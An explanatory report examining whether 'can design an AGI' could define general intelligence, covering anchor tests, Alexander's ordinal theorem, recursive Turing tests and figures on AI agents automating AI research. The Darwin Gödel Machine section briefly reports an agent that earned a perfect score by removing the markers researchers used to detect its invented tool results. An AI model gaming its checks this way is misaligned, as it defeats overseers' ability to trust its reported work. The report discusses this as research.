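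Supporters can answer that no such specialist is possible, because AI research draws on every general ability. A researcher has to read other people's work, form hypotheses, write programs, find out why an experiment failed and decide what to try next with a limited budget. Hall cites a remark by the computer scientist Lou Steinberg that supports part of this claim. A short description of what a program should do leaves out most of the details, and filling them in can require any kind of knowledge about the world. For example, someone asked to write a booking system for a dentist needs to know that patients cancel and that dentists take lunch breaks.

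The designer of a learning machine does not need to know everything it will learn. Turing proposed building a "child machine" and educating it, partly because that would take far less work than programming an adult mind. Engineers who cannot cook have trained language models that explain how to make a soufflé. A system specialised in AI design might therefore need to know a lot about learning but little about most other subjects. Much AI research also takes place at a computer and produces results that a program can score, which suits a narrow system.

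The specialist would still be narrow even if it could meet any other demand by building an AGI and passing the work on. The general ability would belong to the new machine, just as somebody who can always telephone a good lawyer is still not a lawyer.

Whether a narrow system could design an AGI is a factual question that can't be settled by defining "design". AI research involves many kinds of work, so designing an AGI would be good evidence of broad ability if the candidate did most of that work itself. The evidence would be weaker if people chose the research problem, supplied the data and wrote the program that scored the results. It would be almost no evidence of abilities that the work never uses, such as comforting a frightened child.

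### What counts as designing

One could reply that evolution, blind search and the script don't design anything, because designing means understanding what one is making and choosing its features for reasons. Evolution, for example, cannot plan a set of changes that are useful only together. Living cells use 64 three-letter DNA "words" to specify only 20 standard amino acids and a stop signal. An engineer might reassign a redundant word to a new amino acid and edit every gene that contained it. Evolution would have to make all those changes at once by chance, since reassigning the word alone would disrupt proteins throughout the cell.

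This reply excludes the false passes but brings back Harris's question about what "understand" means. The design criterion was attractive partly because people might apply it without a theory of intelligence, but understanding is about as hard to define as intelligence. A strict standard would also exclude human engineers, who cannot explain in detail how the language models they train do what they do. Good expected something like this in 1965, when he thought the builders of an ultraintelligent machine might not need detailed knowledge of meaning, because the machine's artificial neural network would largely take care of it if they chose the right parameters.

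Under a more modest standard, the examiner could ask the candidate why it chose one component over another and what would happen without it, then test the prediction by experiment. A candidate whose predictions were usually right would understand its design well enough to count as the designer. This standard would exclude both the script and evolution, since neither could answer the questions.

Hein and Condat (2018), in *Can Machines Design?*, try to describe design formally. They adopt a distinction from the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden between exploratory and transformational creativity. Exploratory creativity means searching a range of possibilities under given rules, as when an architect tries out floor plans in an established style. Transformational creativity means changing the rules or the range, as when an architect invents a new style.

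To get both in one system, they start from the Gödel machine, a theoretical self-modifying program proposed by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. The machine has a utility function *u*, which is the total reward it can expect in future given its own state and its surroundings. It rewrites part of its code only after finding a mathematical proof that

*u*(rewrite now) > *u*(do not rewrite now).

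Hein and Condat's "design Gödel machine" would work like this:

1. One part of the program combines components according to its current rules and proposes a design, for example for a car.
2. The machine receives a reward that depends on how well the design meets the requirements, such as low fuel consumption.
3. Another part searches for a proof that different rules, or a different order of design steps, would earn more.
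4. If it finds one, the machine adopts the change. It can revise the part that searches for proofs in the same way.

The script in the earlier example neither explores possibilities nor changes its rules. Blind search explores, but always by the same rule. Evolution also explores, and its most basic rules, such as the genetic code, have hardly changed. Requiring transformational creativity would therefore exclude the script and blind search, and probably evolution. It would not exclude the narrow specialist, which could freely revise its own methods of AI design. Hein and Condat note that existing programs showed every form of creativity, but each only in a narrow field such as jokes or poetry.

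Hein and Condat's account is also too demanding to define design, because engineers hardly ever prove that a new method will be better before they adopt it. Hein and Condat had not built their machine, and they warn that it would need enormous computing power for any realistic task. They also mention AGI theorist Marcus Hutter's view that any generally intelligent system is necessarily creative. Like Good's argument, this is a reason to expect design ability from an intelligent system, and it doesn't support inferring intelligence from design ability.

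Bringsjord and two colleagues took a different approach and looked at what the system's makers can explain. In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer planned by Charles Babbage, "has no pretensions to *originate* anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci (2001), in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, turned her remark into a test, because they thought that Turing's encouraged programmers to rely on tricks. Riedl (2014), in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, gives its three conditions:

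- The system produces some output.
- It does so by a process that it can repeat, and not through a chance hardware fault.
- Its designer, or someone with the same knowledge and resources, cannot explain how it produced the output.

The script fails the third condition because the people who wrote it can explain every step. Blind search also fails, because its programmer can explain exactly why it stopped where it did. The test does not apply to evolution, which has no designer.

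Whether any system can pass the test depends on how much the designer has to explain. Riedl objects that anyone able to build the system could also explain its output, given enough time, even if the system learns, because the designer could work out what data it must have learned from. On this reading, no system could pass. If the designer only has to be unable to explain the output in practice, the test is far too easy. Engineers often cannot say why a large neural network recommended one film and not another, but this does not show that the network has a creative mind.

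The verdict would also change whenever the engineers learned more about their system, even if the system stayed the same. Good noticed something similar in chess. Many ideas that an amateur needs imagination to find are routine for a master, so a program can seem imaginative even to the person who wrote it.

In Riedl's own version, which does not depend on anyone's ignorance, a human evaluator chooses a type of artefact, such as a story or a painting, and sets constraints in ordinary language. For example, the evaluator might ask for a story in which aliens abduct a boy and a girl saves the world with the help of a talking cat. The system passes that round if the evaluator accepts the result as a story that meets every constraint, and the story need not be better than an average unskilled person could write. Each evaluator then adds constraints one at a time until the system fails. The system's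 score is the average number of constraints at which it fails. Riedl sets no threshold above which a system counts as intelligent.

Letting the evaluator add constraints solves the problem of the script in much the same way as Good's shuffled chess pieces. Riedl also includes a human referee, who vetoes any task that would be unrealistic for an average person. This rule meets the demand that most humans be able to pass a test of general intelligence, but it would also prevent an evaluator from asking the system to design an AGI.

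Another difficulty without the veto is that the evaluator would need an anchor test to accept a new machine as an AGI, whereas anyone can check whether a story contains a talking cat.

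## Circularity and the need for an anchor test

Without an anchor test, the design criterion cannot fully define AGI, because it says only that an AGI is whatever can design an AGI. A definition can use the term it defines if it also identifies some cases independently. For example, a country can define its citizens as the people on a founding list plus anyone with a citizen for a parent. An official can apply this rule to anybody by tracing their ancestry back to the list. If the country loses the list, the official still knows that citizens' children are citizens, but can no longer determine who is one. An evaluator who uses only the design criterion has the same problem, because the criterion doesn't identify any AGI to start from.

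### Six systems that make one another

Imagine a world that contains only six systems:

- A makes copies of itself and nothing else.
- B, a machine, designs C.
- H, a human laboratory, also designs C.
- C designs nothing.
- D designs E, and E designs D.

For now, this report counts copying as designing. Under the definition, a system is an AGI if and only if it designs at least one AGI.

Four different sets of AGIs are consistent with this rule. The first is the empty set, because if there are no AGIs, no system designs one, so none qualifies. The second contains only A, since A designs itself and no other system designs A. The third contains D and E, which design each other, and the fourth contains A, D and E. No consistent set includes C, which designs nothing, or B and H, which design only C.

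Logicians usually settle a rule like this by choosing either the smallest or the largest set that satisfies it. The smallest set here is empty, so nothing could ever be an AGI. The largest contains A, D and E, which makes the copier an AGI but excludes the laboratory, even if C can do everything a person can.

A rule against counting copies would exclude A but not D and E. D might be a mould and E its spores, since moulds make spores and spores grow into moulds. The criterion would treat two brilliant machines the same way, because it considers only which things make which others.

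### What an anchor test adds

Now suppose that C passes an anchor test and the other five do not. Under the revised rule, a system is an AGI if it passes the anchor test or designs an AGI. The smallest set that satisfies this rule contains C, which passes the test, and B and H, which design C. It has no other members because nothing designs B or H.

| Reading of the rule | Systems that count as AGIs |
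|---|---|
| No anchor test, smallest set | None |
| No anchor test, largest set | A, D and E |
| C passes an anchor test, smallest set | B, C and H |
| C passes an anchor test, largest set | All six |

The largest set is still useless, because A still designs A. Anyone who adds an anchor test must therefore also choose the smallest set.

The anchor test now determines which systems count as AGI. If the examiner replaced it with a test that only A passes, such as surviving in boiling water, A would become the only AGI, even though all six systems would still design the same things as before.

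The rule counts B as an AGI although B failed the anchor test. If the test is perfect, B is not an AGI, and the rule is wrong to include it. The design clause can therefore improve the verdicts only if the test sometimes fails a generally intelligent system. For instance, a conversational test would fail B if B understood a great deal but had no language. Having designed C could then be the best available evidence of B's intelligence, though it would still be evidence rather than part of a definition.

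The revised rule also admits systems that only design other designers. Suppose a seventh system, G, designs B and nothing else. G qualifies because B does, anything that designs G qualifies too, and so on for any number of steps. Evolution would qualify because it produced the people in H. Each step weakens the connection between the system and the test that C passed.

An examiner can prevent this by counting a system as AGI only if it passes the anchor test or designs something that does. This version of the criterion excludes G and is no longer circular, since the examiner can apply it without knowing what "AGI" means. But it is the anchor test with a design task added.

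### Alexander's class of programs

Samuel Allen Alexander encountered the same circularity when he looked for a mathematical object that would capture the ability to write AGIs. He explains that "a program that prints programs" captures only the ability to write programs, and "a program that prints programs that print programs" captures only the ability to write program-writing programs. Longer phrases of this kind have the same defect. He wanted a class whose members print members of the same class, and he defined it as the smallest set of programs such that a program belongs exactly when all its outputs do.

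The design criterion requires at least one output to be in the class, while Alexander requires every output to be. His version has a starting point because a program that prints nothing has no outputs outside the class. Under his rule, C would belong in the six-system world because it designs nothing, B and H would follow, and A, D and E would stay out. The anchor test selected the same three members. But a brick would also belong, since it designs nothing. Alexander uses the programs in his class as names for ordinals and does not suggest that they are intelligent.

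Ordinals extend the counting numbers beyond infinity. After 0, 1, 2 and all the other finite numbers comes ω (omega), the smallest ordinal greater than every one of them, followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on. Alexander gives each program in his class the smallest ordinal that is greater than the ordinals of all its outputs:

| Program | What it prints | Ordinal |
|---|---|---|
| `End` | Nothing | 0 |
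| `Print('End')` | The program for 0 | 1 |
| `Print('Print('End')')` | The program for 1 | 2 |
| A loop that keeps wrapping its last output in another `Print` | The programs for 0, 1, 2 and so on, forever | ω |

A program that prints the ω program has the ordinal ω + 1. A program that prints itself is not in the class, since its ordinal would have to be greater than itself.

Naming large ordinals takes ingenuity. Anyone can get from ω to ω + 1, ω + 2 and ω + 3 by adding one more `Print`, but this never reaches ω·2, the smallest ordinal greater than all of those, which requires a new loop that starts from the ω program. Adding more loops in the same way gives ω·3 and ω·4, but reaching ω², the smallest ordinal greater than all of these, requires a program that writes the loops itself. Alexander (2019), in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, conjectures that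 each such leap takes more intelligence than the one before.

Alexander therefore measures an idealised AGI by the programs that it knows to be in the class. The AGI's level is the smallest ordinal greater than the ordinals of all those programs. He accepts that this measures only one kind of intelligence, based on mathematical knowledge, and that an AGI could be good at solving problems but poor at ordinals.

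### Why the parent outranks the child

Alexander calls an AGI truthful if everything it knows is true. His theorem is that if a truthful AGI, X, creates a truthful AGI, Y, and knows both Y's code and that Y is truthful, then X has a higher level than Y. The proof runs as follows:

1. X imagines ordering Y to spend eternity listing programs that Y knows to be in the class.
2. Since X knows Y's code, it can write a program, P, that would print exactly this list.
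3. Since X knows that Y is truthful, it knows that everything on the list really is in the class. All of P's outputs therefore belong to the class, so P belongs too.
4. P's ordinal is the smallest one greater than everything on Y's list, which is Y's level.
5. X knows that P is in the class, so X's level is greater than P's ordinal, and therefore greater than Y's level.

Suppose Y could name every finite number but nothing larger. Y's level would be ω. X could write a program that prints Y's whole list, which would have the ordinal ω, so X's level would be at least ω + 1. X only has to insert Y's code into a larger program and reason about the result, without ever having to run Y.

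If Y creates a child of its own in the same way, that child ranks lower still. Such a line must end, because no sequence of ordinals descends forever. A sequence that starts at ω must drop to a finite number at its first step, and if that number is a million, at most a million steps remain. The theorem does not limit the number of generations, since the first drop can be to any finite number. Alexander calls this theorem the Knight-Darwin law for AGIs, after a principle named for Andrew Knight and Charles Darwin, which says that no line of organisms can continue forever with only one parent in every generation.

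The result also affects the circular definition, under which any AGI would have to design another, which would have to design another, and so on forever. A, D and E satisfied that definition only because their lines never end, since A makes A, while D and E make each other. If "design" means what X does in the theorem, working alone and knowing the child's code and truthfulness, such endless lines are impossible. The definition's only solution is then the empty set, meaning that nothing can be an AGI under it.

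Alexander notes that even a truthful AGI that knows its own code and prints a copy of itself cannot know that the copy is truthful. If it did, it would know that it was truthful itself, which the logician W. N. Reinhardt proved impossible for an idealised machine that knows its own code.

### Where real AI development differs

In 2019 Alexander presented the theorem as evidence against an intelligence explosion, in which machines keep designing better machines. He also described a way around the theorem, in which two AGIs each write half of a child's code and keep their half secret from the other. If they trusted each other, they could both trust the child, but neither would know its full code, so the theorem would not apply. His main conclusion in 2020, based on this loophole, was that AGIs must sometimes collaborate if their line is to continue. The loophole fails if a single AGI created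 both parents and can work out the child's code and truthfulness from theirs, because that AGI would still outrank the child.

AI companies rely on collaboration, but usually not of this secretive kind. A company that trains a language model has all of its parameters, so it could know the model's code in Alexander's sense. But the company does not know that the model is truthful, and language models state many falsehoods. Without the premise that the model is truthful, nobody can infer that everything on its list belongs to the class, so the proof fails at its third step.

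The theorem also assumes that an AGI knows everything that follows from what it knows. In this sense, programmers already know every move of a chess program that always beats them, because with unlimited time they could work out each move from the code. Alexander accepts that the child may be faster than its parent and better at practical problems. People who hope for or fear better AI systems generally have such practical abilities in mind.

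Real AI systems also learn from data that their designers have never read. Alexander answers that one could tell the parent exactly what the child has observed before comparing them. The theorem would then apply only to a parent that has received all the child's data, not to the parent as it was when it designed the child. The theorem therefore does not rule out a designer whose creation later learns more than the designer ever knew.

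Even in its idealised setting, the theorem does not help an examiner recognise an AGI, because it assumes that both parent and child are AGIs. The examiner still needs an anchor test to recognise one.

### Whether any anchor test could be perfect

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, asks what could make the claim that a system is an AGI precise enough to prove or refute. He writes the claim as

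AGI(*A* | *T*, *μ*, *Π*, *B*),

where *A* is the system, *T* is a family of tasks, *μ* is how often each task comes up, *Π* is the scoring method and *B* is the budget of time, memory and other resources. To qualify, the system must meet nine conditions, which include doing well on most tasks, learning new ones quickly, benefiting from experience, combining skills and judging its own chances of success accurately. He derives four main results:

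1. Generality is relative to the mix of tasks, so a system can be an AGI for one mix and not for another.
2. The status is fragile, because a shift in the mix can remove it.
3. Practice on a limited number of tasks supports only limited conclusions about performance on new ones.
4. No procedure can correctly certify, for every possible system, whether it is an AGI.

The relativity result is simple and convincing. A system that handles paperwork well but plans repairs badly might succeed on 95% of the tasks in a tax office and 40% of those in a garage. Requiring it to do well under every possible mix of tasks does not help, because one mix consists entirely of its worst task, and Majumdar proves that the system's guaranteed average is exactly its score on that task. Whoever sets an anchor test therefore has to choose the tasks, and this choice partly determines what "AGI" means.

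Majumdar overstates the fragility when he writes that "arbitrarily small" shifts can remove the status, because this is true only of a system exactly at the test's failure limit. His proof replaces part of the task mix with a task that the system fails, and that part has to be large enough to push the failure rate over the limit. Suppose the test allows 5% failures. A system that never fails on the current mix keeps its status until tasks it fails make up more than 5% of the new one. If it already fails 4% of the time, replacing just over 1% of the mix is enough.

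He makes a similar mistake about robustness, arguing that a guarantee fails if some change harms the system's performance on any share of tasks, however small. This is true only if the guarantee allows no exceptions. If it allows exceptions on 5% of tasks, it still holds after a change that harms performance on 1% of them.

### The argument from Rice's theorem

The claim that no procedure can certify AGI rests on a theorem Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem concerns properties of a program's behavior rather than its code. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property.

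A perfect certifier for AGI cannot exist. Suppose one did. For any program M, we could write a new program, Q, that first runs M without showing any output and then, if M ever finishes, behaves exactly like a known AGI. If M never finishes, Q never does anything. Q is therefore an AGI exactly when M finishes, so we could find out whether M finishes by running the certifier on Q. This would work for every M, but Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell for every program whether it will finish.

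Majumdar's own definition weakens this argument, because it gives every system a budget. If each task has a time limit of a day, the examiner can run Q for a day and fail it if nothing has happened, without finding out whether M would have finished. Rice's theorem covers all programs, including those that run forever. *Primitive recursive functions versus partial recursive functions* (2016) notes that the theorem is false for primitive recursive functions, a large class whose standard programs always finish.

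Hoyrup (2015), in *A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions*, worked out exactly which properties a procedure can decide for such restricted classes. Some of these properties concern a program's behaviour on infinitely many inputs. A procedure can still decide them by checking finitely many inputs, because the program's position in a numbered list of all programs in the class limits how complicated its behaviour can be. Certifying AGI under a budget might still be impossible when there are infinitely many tasks, but that would need a separate proof.

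Even where Rice's theorem applies, it excludes only a procedure that works for every program. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) cautions that the theorem does not rule out deciding particular cases. An examiner could correctly judge every system that anyone ever builds and still have no method for artificial puzzles like Q.

Majumdar also concludes that an AI system cannot certify itself, and that plans for recursive self-improvement are ill-posed if they require a system to certify that its successor is an AGI. These conclusions follow only if the certificate must be correct in every case. Engineers rarely have such certificates for what they build. They rely on testing a large sample of cases, and an AI designer could likewise test its successor on a large sample of tasks.

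### What finite testing can do

Once somebody has chosen the mix of tasks, sampling from it works like an opinion poll. If the examiner draws *n* fresh tasks at random and marks each as a success or failure, the standard error of the success rate is at most 0.5/√*n*. This is five percentage points for 100 tasks and half a point for 10,000.

Scores on tasks that a system has practised on are less reliable, because the system may have fitted itself to those particular tasks. Majumdar adapts a known bound for this case. On average, the gap between the score on *n* practised tasks and the expected score on new ones is at most

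√(2*I*/*n*),

where *I* measures how much the trained system depends on the particular tasks it happened to receive. If *I* stays the same, four times as many tasks halve the bound. Majumdar adds that when *I* is small, observed gains are poor evidence of real ones. His formula implies the opposite, because a smaller *I* guarantees that the practice score is closer to the true one.

Rare failures are harder to find. If the system cannot do 1% of the tasks in the mix, a random sample of 100 tasks will miss all of them about 37% of the time, and a sample of 500 will do so less than 1% of the time. For a fixed mix, an examiner can make the risk of error as small as they like by taking a larger sample, but sampling cannot show whether the mix was the right one.

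### Machines as judges

The examiner must also be qualified. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that any supervisor able to audit a general AI for safety must itself be a general AI and so needs its own supervisor, without end. Certifying general intelligence need not lead to the same regress, because a clerk with an answer key can mark an exam that the clerk could not pass, though somebody has to write the key. The regress is a greater risk when the judge must rely on its own intelligence, as in the Turing test.

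Hernández-Orallo, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues, in *Turing Tests with Turing Machines*, ask what would happen if machines took over every role. They point out that the ordinary test takes both the judge and the player to be imitated from the human population. One could equally hold a canine test, in which dogs judge who is a dog. To remove the human reference, they propose a recursive Turing test:

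1. Start with a large population of programs and a weight for each, for example with simpler programs weighted more heavily.
2. Test each program against others drawn at random according to their weights.
3. Raise the weights of the programs that score well, and repeat.

In one version, a program's new weight is a mixture of its old weight and its score. If two programs start with weights of 0.5, score 0.8 and 0.2, and the old weight and the score count equally, their new weights are 0.65 and 0.35. Over many rounds the opponents should become more intelligent, so doing well against them should be stronger evidence of intelligence.

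The test still needs an anchor, which consists of the starting weights and the choice of game. In *Turing Machines and Recursive Turing Tests*, a companion paper, Hernández-Orallo, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues suggest that the starting weights may have little effect on the final result, though they do not prove it. They add that no computer could carry out the full procedure in general, and propose a chess-style rating system as a practical substitute. Even if the starting weights had no effect on the result, the game would still determine what the winners are good at. Their main example is matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails and one of them wins if the coins match. A champion at this game is good at one skill, predicting an opponent's next move.

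Using imitation as the game creates a different problem. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues note that some unintelligent programs are harder to imitate than many intelligent ones because their behaviour is complicated. Successfully imitating an opponent is therefore good evidence of intelligence only if the opponent is already known to be intelligent.

Pairwise contests also do not necessarily produce a ranking. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues describe three very simple programs that play matching pennies. The second beats the first and the first beats the third, but the second and third draw.

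### Turing orderings

Mitropolsky (2026), in *What is Intelligence?*, tries to rank AI systems by imitation alone. To compare two kinds of system, A and B, a copy of B acts as judge and converses with a hidden partner, which is equally likely to be another copy of B or a copy of A pretending to be B. If the judge can do hardly any better than guessing, A ranks at least as high as B. Mitropolsky reasons that A can then do everything B can do, as far as B can tell. He calls the result a Turing ordering.

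"Can pass as" is a proper ordering only if A can pass as C whenever A can pass as B and B can pass as C. Imitating C is one of the things B can do, but a trial of A against B tests A's imitation of C only if the judge asks for it. Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, prove that the relation carries over in this way under several conditions, one of which is that B, as judge, sometimes asks for the imitation. If B asks in only one game out of ten, A's imitation of C could be ten times as easy to detect as its overall result against B suggests. Another condition is that B, when imitating C, also judges very much as C would.

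They also give an example in which a system fails however intelligent it is. All copies of B store the same secret password, and the judge asks for it. A cannot know the password, so B always catches it. If A may question a copy of B beforehand, it can ask for the password and then imitate B perfectly.

Mitropolsky and colleagues ran 2,160 trials with nine language models, eight of them released between December 2025 and early March 2026. At the strictest threshold, the relation was just under 60% transitive, meaning that it often failed to carry over from pair to pair. They therefore also scored each model on its average success as imitator and judge. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with 0.77, and the small Ministral 8B came last with 0.45. The ranking matched that of a leading benchmark index except for two swapped pairs of neighbours. Models that imitated well did not always judge well.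 OpenAI's GPT-5.4 deceived the judge in 91% of its games as imitator, but as a judge it was right only 55% of the time.

The judges asked about mathematics, science and other subjects far more often than people do in Turing tests, but they relied even more on signs of identity such as style and formatting. The match with benchmarks is therefore some evidence that the scores reflect ability and not just skill at mimicry. But this evidence comes from the benchmarks, which serve as an anchor test. The ordering alone only ranks models against one another and doesn't show where general intelligence begins.

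A program that answers "yes" to everything shows why the anchor has to come from outside the relation. Two versions of it that differ only in name cannot tell each other apart, so each ranks at least as high as the other. Like D and E, which design each other, they satisfy the relation without any intelligence.

In the ordinary Turing test, B is a human. People are both the judges and the players whom the machine imitates, and nobody tests them for general intelligence first, because everyone already accepts that they have it. This shared belief anchors the test, so the conversational criterion is not circular, and the people in H would qualify as generally intelligent before they had designed anything.

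## How much of AI design current systems can do

AI systems carry out much of the everyday work of building new ones, and some companies now publish figures on how much. No company has reported an AI system that developed its own successor without people. Language models do this work as agents, running programs, reading the results and deciding what to try next, sometimes for hours.

Making a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, involves several kinds of work. Researchers choose a problem, such as why models lose track of long documents, and propose a solution. They write code to test the idea on a small model, run the experiment and judge whether the improvement is real. They then use the ideas that work in the full model's training run, which they must monitor constantly for faults.

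Agents do far more of some of these jobs than of others. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) sorts the output of the company's agents by type of research work. Output grew in every category between January and August, but high-level planning remained a minimal share. The amount of text is only a rough guide to the work done, since a decision to abandon a project takes one sentence and the project's code may take thousands of lines. The share also depends on what staff chose to delegate, so planning's small share doesn't show that the agents would plan badly.

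### Writing the code

AI has taken over more of the coding than of any other step. Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's code before the release of its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. By May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's main codebase. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer there added eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024.

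Anthropic acknowledges that counting lines of code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In March 2026 it also polled 130 research staff, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then a new model, as without any AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower, since developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for providing little evidence about the overall risk from automated research, partly because of its sample size and how it framed its questions (METR, 2026).

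Records of real work are better evidence than polls. Anthropic had a separate copy of Claude read the records of Claude's coding sessions and count a success only if Claude clearly finished the job without needing correction. On the most open-ended problems, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one of these cases, a routine upgrade had begun crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and little else, and in about two hours it traced the crashes to one obscure setting. Anthropic estimates that a person would have needed two or three days.

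OpenAI's agents had more uneven results. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) covers OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026), published in November and subtitled "The jagged frontier". The agents succeeded at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. The two companies' figures are not comparable because the tasks and scoring methods differ.

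A model that writes 80% of the code has not necessarily done 80% of the design. An engineer who tells Claude exactly which method to use has made the important design choice, even if Claude writes all the code. But Anthropic reports that its staff now only have to supply the goal for engineering work and can leave the method to Claude. Where that is true, Claude does part of the design.

### Running experiments and training models

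Anthropic gives each new model the same miniature research task. The model receives code that trains a small language model, and has to make the code run as fast as possible while it still passes fixed correctness checks. It rewrites the code, times it and tries again. Jack Clark, in *Automating AI Research*, an issue of his newsletter Import AI, lists the average results:

| Model | Date | Speedup over the starting code |
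|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2.9 times |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16.5 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 30 times |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 52 times |

A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the training code four times faster. If training took 52 minutes with the original code, it would take 13 minutes with the person's version and one minute with Mythos Preview's. Anthropic warns that the speedup depends heavily on how wasteful the starting code is, and that nobody should expect the same gain in real training. Comparisons between models are more reliable, because all the models started from the same code. Neither Clark nor Anthropic says how far a person would get in a week, so the comparison with people is incomplete.

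This task suits an agent because every attempt is scored by a clock and a set of checks. OpenAI's researchers assign more varied tasks. The company estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed without human intervention 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI's September study used an AI classifier to judge whether sessions succeeded, and left out those with an uncertain outcome. Researchers also choose what to delegate, which may raise the success rate if they avoid tasks they expect an agent to fail. But OpenAI found that they delegated increasingly long and complex work over the year, which would lower the rate.

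Success on single tasks does not make an agent an independent researcher. If a project requires ten tasks in a row and an agent has a 46% chance of completing each one, it would complete all ten about once in 2,400 attempts. An agent would do better on a real project because it can notice a mistake and try again, but the example shows how much a person contributes by stepping in occasionally. In OpenAI's September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one intervention.

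Clark describes PostTrainBench, a test that comes closer to making a model. An agent receives a small "base" model, which has learned to continue text but has had little training in following instructions, and has to train it further to do well on a given benchmark. The test compares the result with the finished version that the base model's developers released. By April 2026 the best agents averaged 25% to 28%, against 51% for the human-made versions. The agents did a real part of model development, but only the last part, because people had already designed the network and trained it on a large body of text. Companies have since released stronger models than the ones in Clark's comparison, so the gap may now be smaller.

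### Proposing ideas

In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which agents had to come up with the ideas themselves. The agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, the question of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise the training of a stronger one. This matters for safety because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are.

The result of each attempt lies on a scale between two known points. The floor is how well the weak supervisor does alone, and the ceiling is how well the strong model does when it learns from correct answers. The score is the share of the gap that a method recovers:

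(result − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

If the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, a method that brought the strong model to 70% would recover half the gap. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. A team of Claude agents then recovered 97% by proposing hypotheses, testing them and sharing findings. The agents worked a combined 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing.

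The agents designed every experiment, which is more than following instructions. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and Clark adds that a researcher gave the agents a starting research direction. Assuming a 40-hour working week, the agents worked perhaps ten times as many hours as the two people. Their method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. A numerical score makes searching for ideas much easier because an agent can try a hundred and keep the best, but a researcher choosing a design for next year's frontier model cannot afford to train a hundred candidates.

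Agents can also propose changes to themselves. Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a coding agent that rewrites its own scaffolding. Scaffolding is the ordinary software around a language model, which gives the model its instructions, its tools for reading and editing files, and rules about when to try again. Where Schmidhuber's Gödel machine needs a proof before each change, the Darwin Gödel Machine relies on an experiment:

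1. The system keeps an archive of agents, which at first contains only one.
2. It picks a parent from the archive, with a preference for agents that score well and have few offspring so far.
3. The parent studies a record of its failures, proposes a new feature and edits its own code to add it.
4. The system tests the resulting child on coding tasks and puts it in the archive if it can still edit code.

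Keeping weaker agents in the archive matters because a change that seems useless at first can lead to a good one later. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a set of real software problems, compared with 20% for the first agent. On a second set of problems, the rate rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The new features included finer editing tools and a step that produces several solutions and chooses between them. One agent that was supposed to stop inventing tool results got a perfect score by removing the markers the researchers used to detect invented results.

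The machine improved how the agent used an existing language model but did not change the model itself. This matters for the design criterion because, if that model were already an AGI, the machine could alter one editing tool and release a "new" AGI whose general intelligence came entirely from the old one. An examiner would have to treat this like a copied file and count only what the machine added.

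### Choosing problems and judging results

Agents have made the least progress in deciding what is worth doing. This skill, which researchers call "research taste", includes knowing which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. It is harder to test than coding because the right answer may not be clear until months later.

Anthropic tried to get around this difficulty with hindsight. It searched records of its researchers' sessions with Claude for moments when the researcher had taken a detour, and found 129. It then showed various models only the work up to each moment and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's was better. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of these comparisons and Mythos Preview won 64%.

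These results look better than they are because the researcher had made a questionable choice in every case. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments at which the researcher's next step was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. How often a model would beat a researcher in ordinary work therefore depends on how often researchers choose badly. If the 20% figure holds for Mythos Preview, it would make the better choice more than half the time only if researchers made questionable choices at over two-thirds of all moments, which seems unlikely for professionals. The test is better evidence that newer models improve on older ones than that models make better choices than researchers.

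*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a different kind of judgement by asking models to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with the paper's estimate of 77% for a human expert. When Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models in November 2026, two scored near chance and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

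With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed at random would usually score between 40% and 60%. The best result is therefore barely distinguishable from guessing, and a score slightly below 50% need not mean that a model judges worse than chance. The experts did not fully agree with one another, which limits how high any score could be. But models that had become much better at coding showed no sign of a similar improvement at this task. Judging proposals seems to be a separate ability, at least for now, and a system that designed an AGI by itself would need a lot of it.

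### How much faster the whole process has become

A company could automate many steps without making better models any sooner, so METR looked for a change in the overall pace of model improvement. Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their combined effort at the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people.

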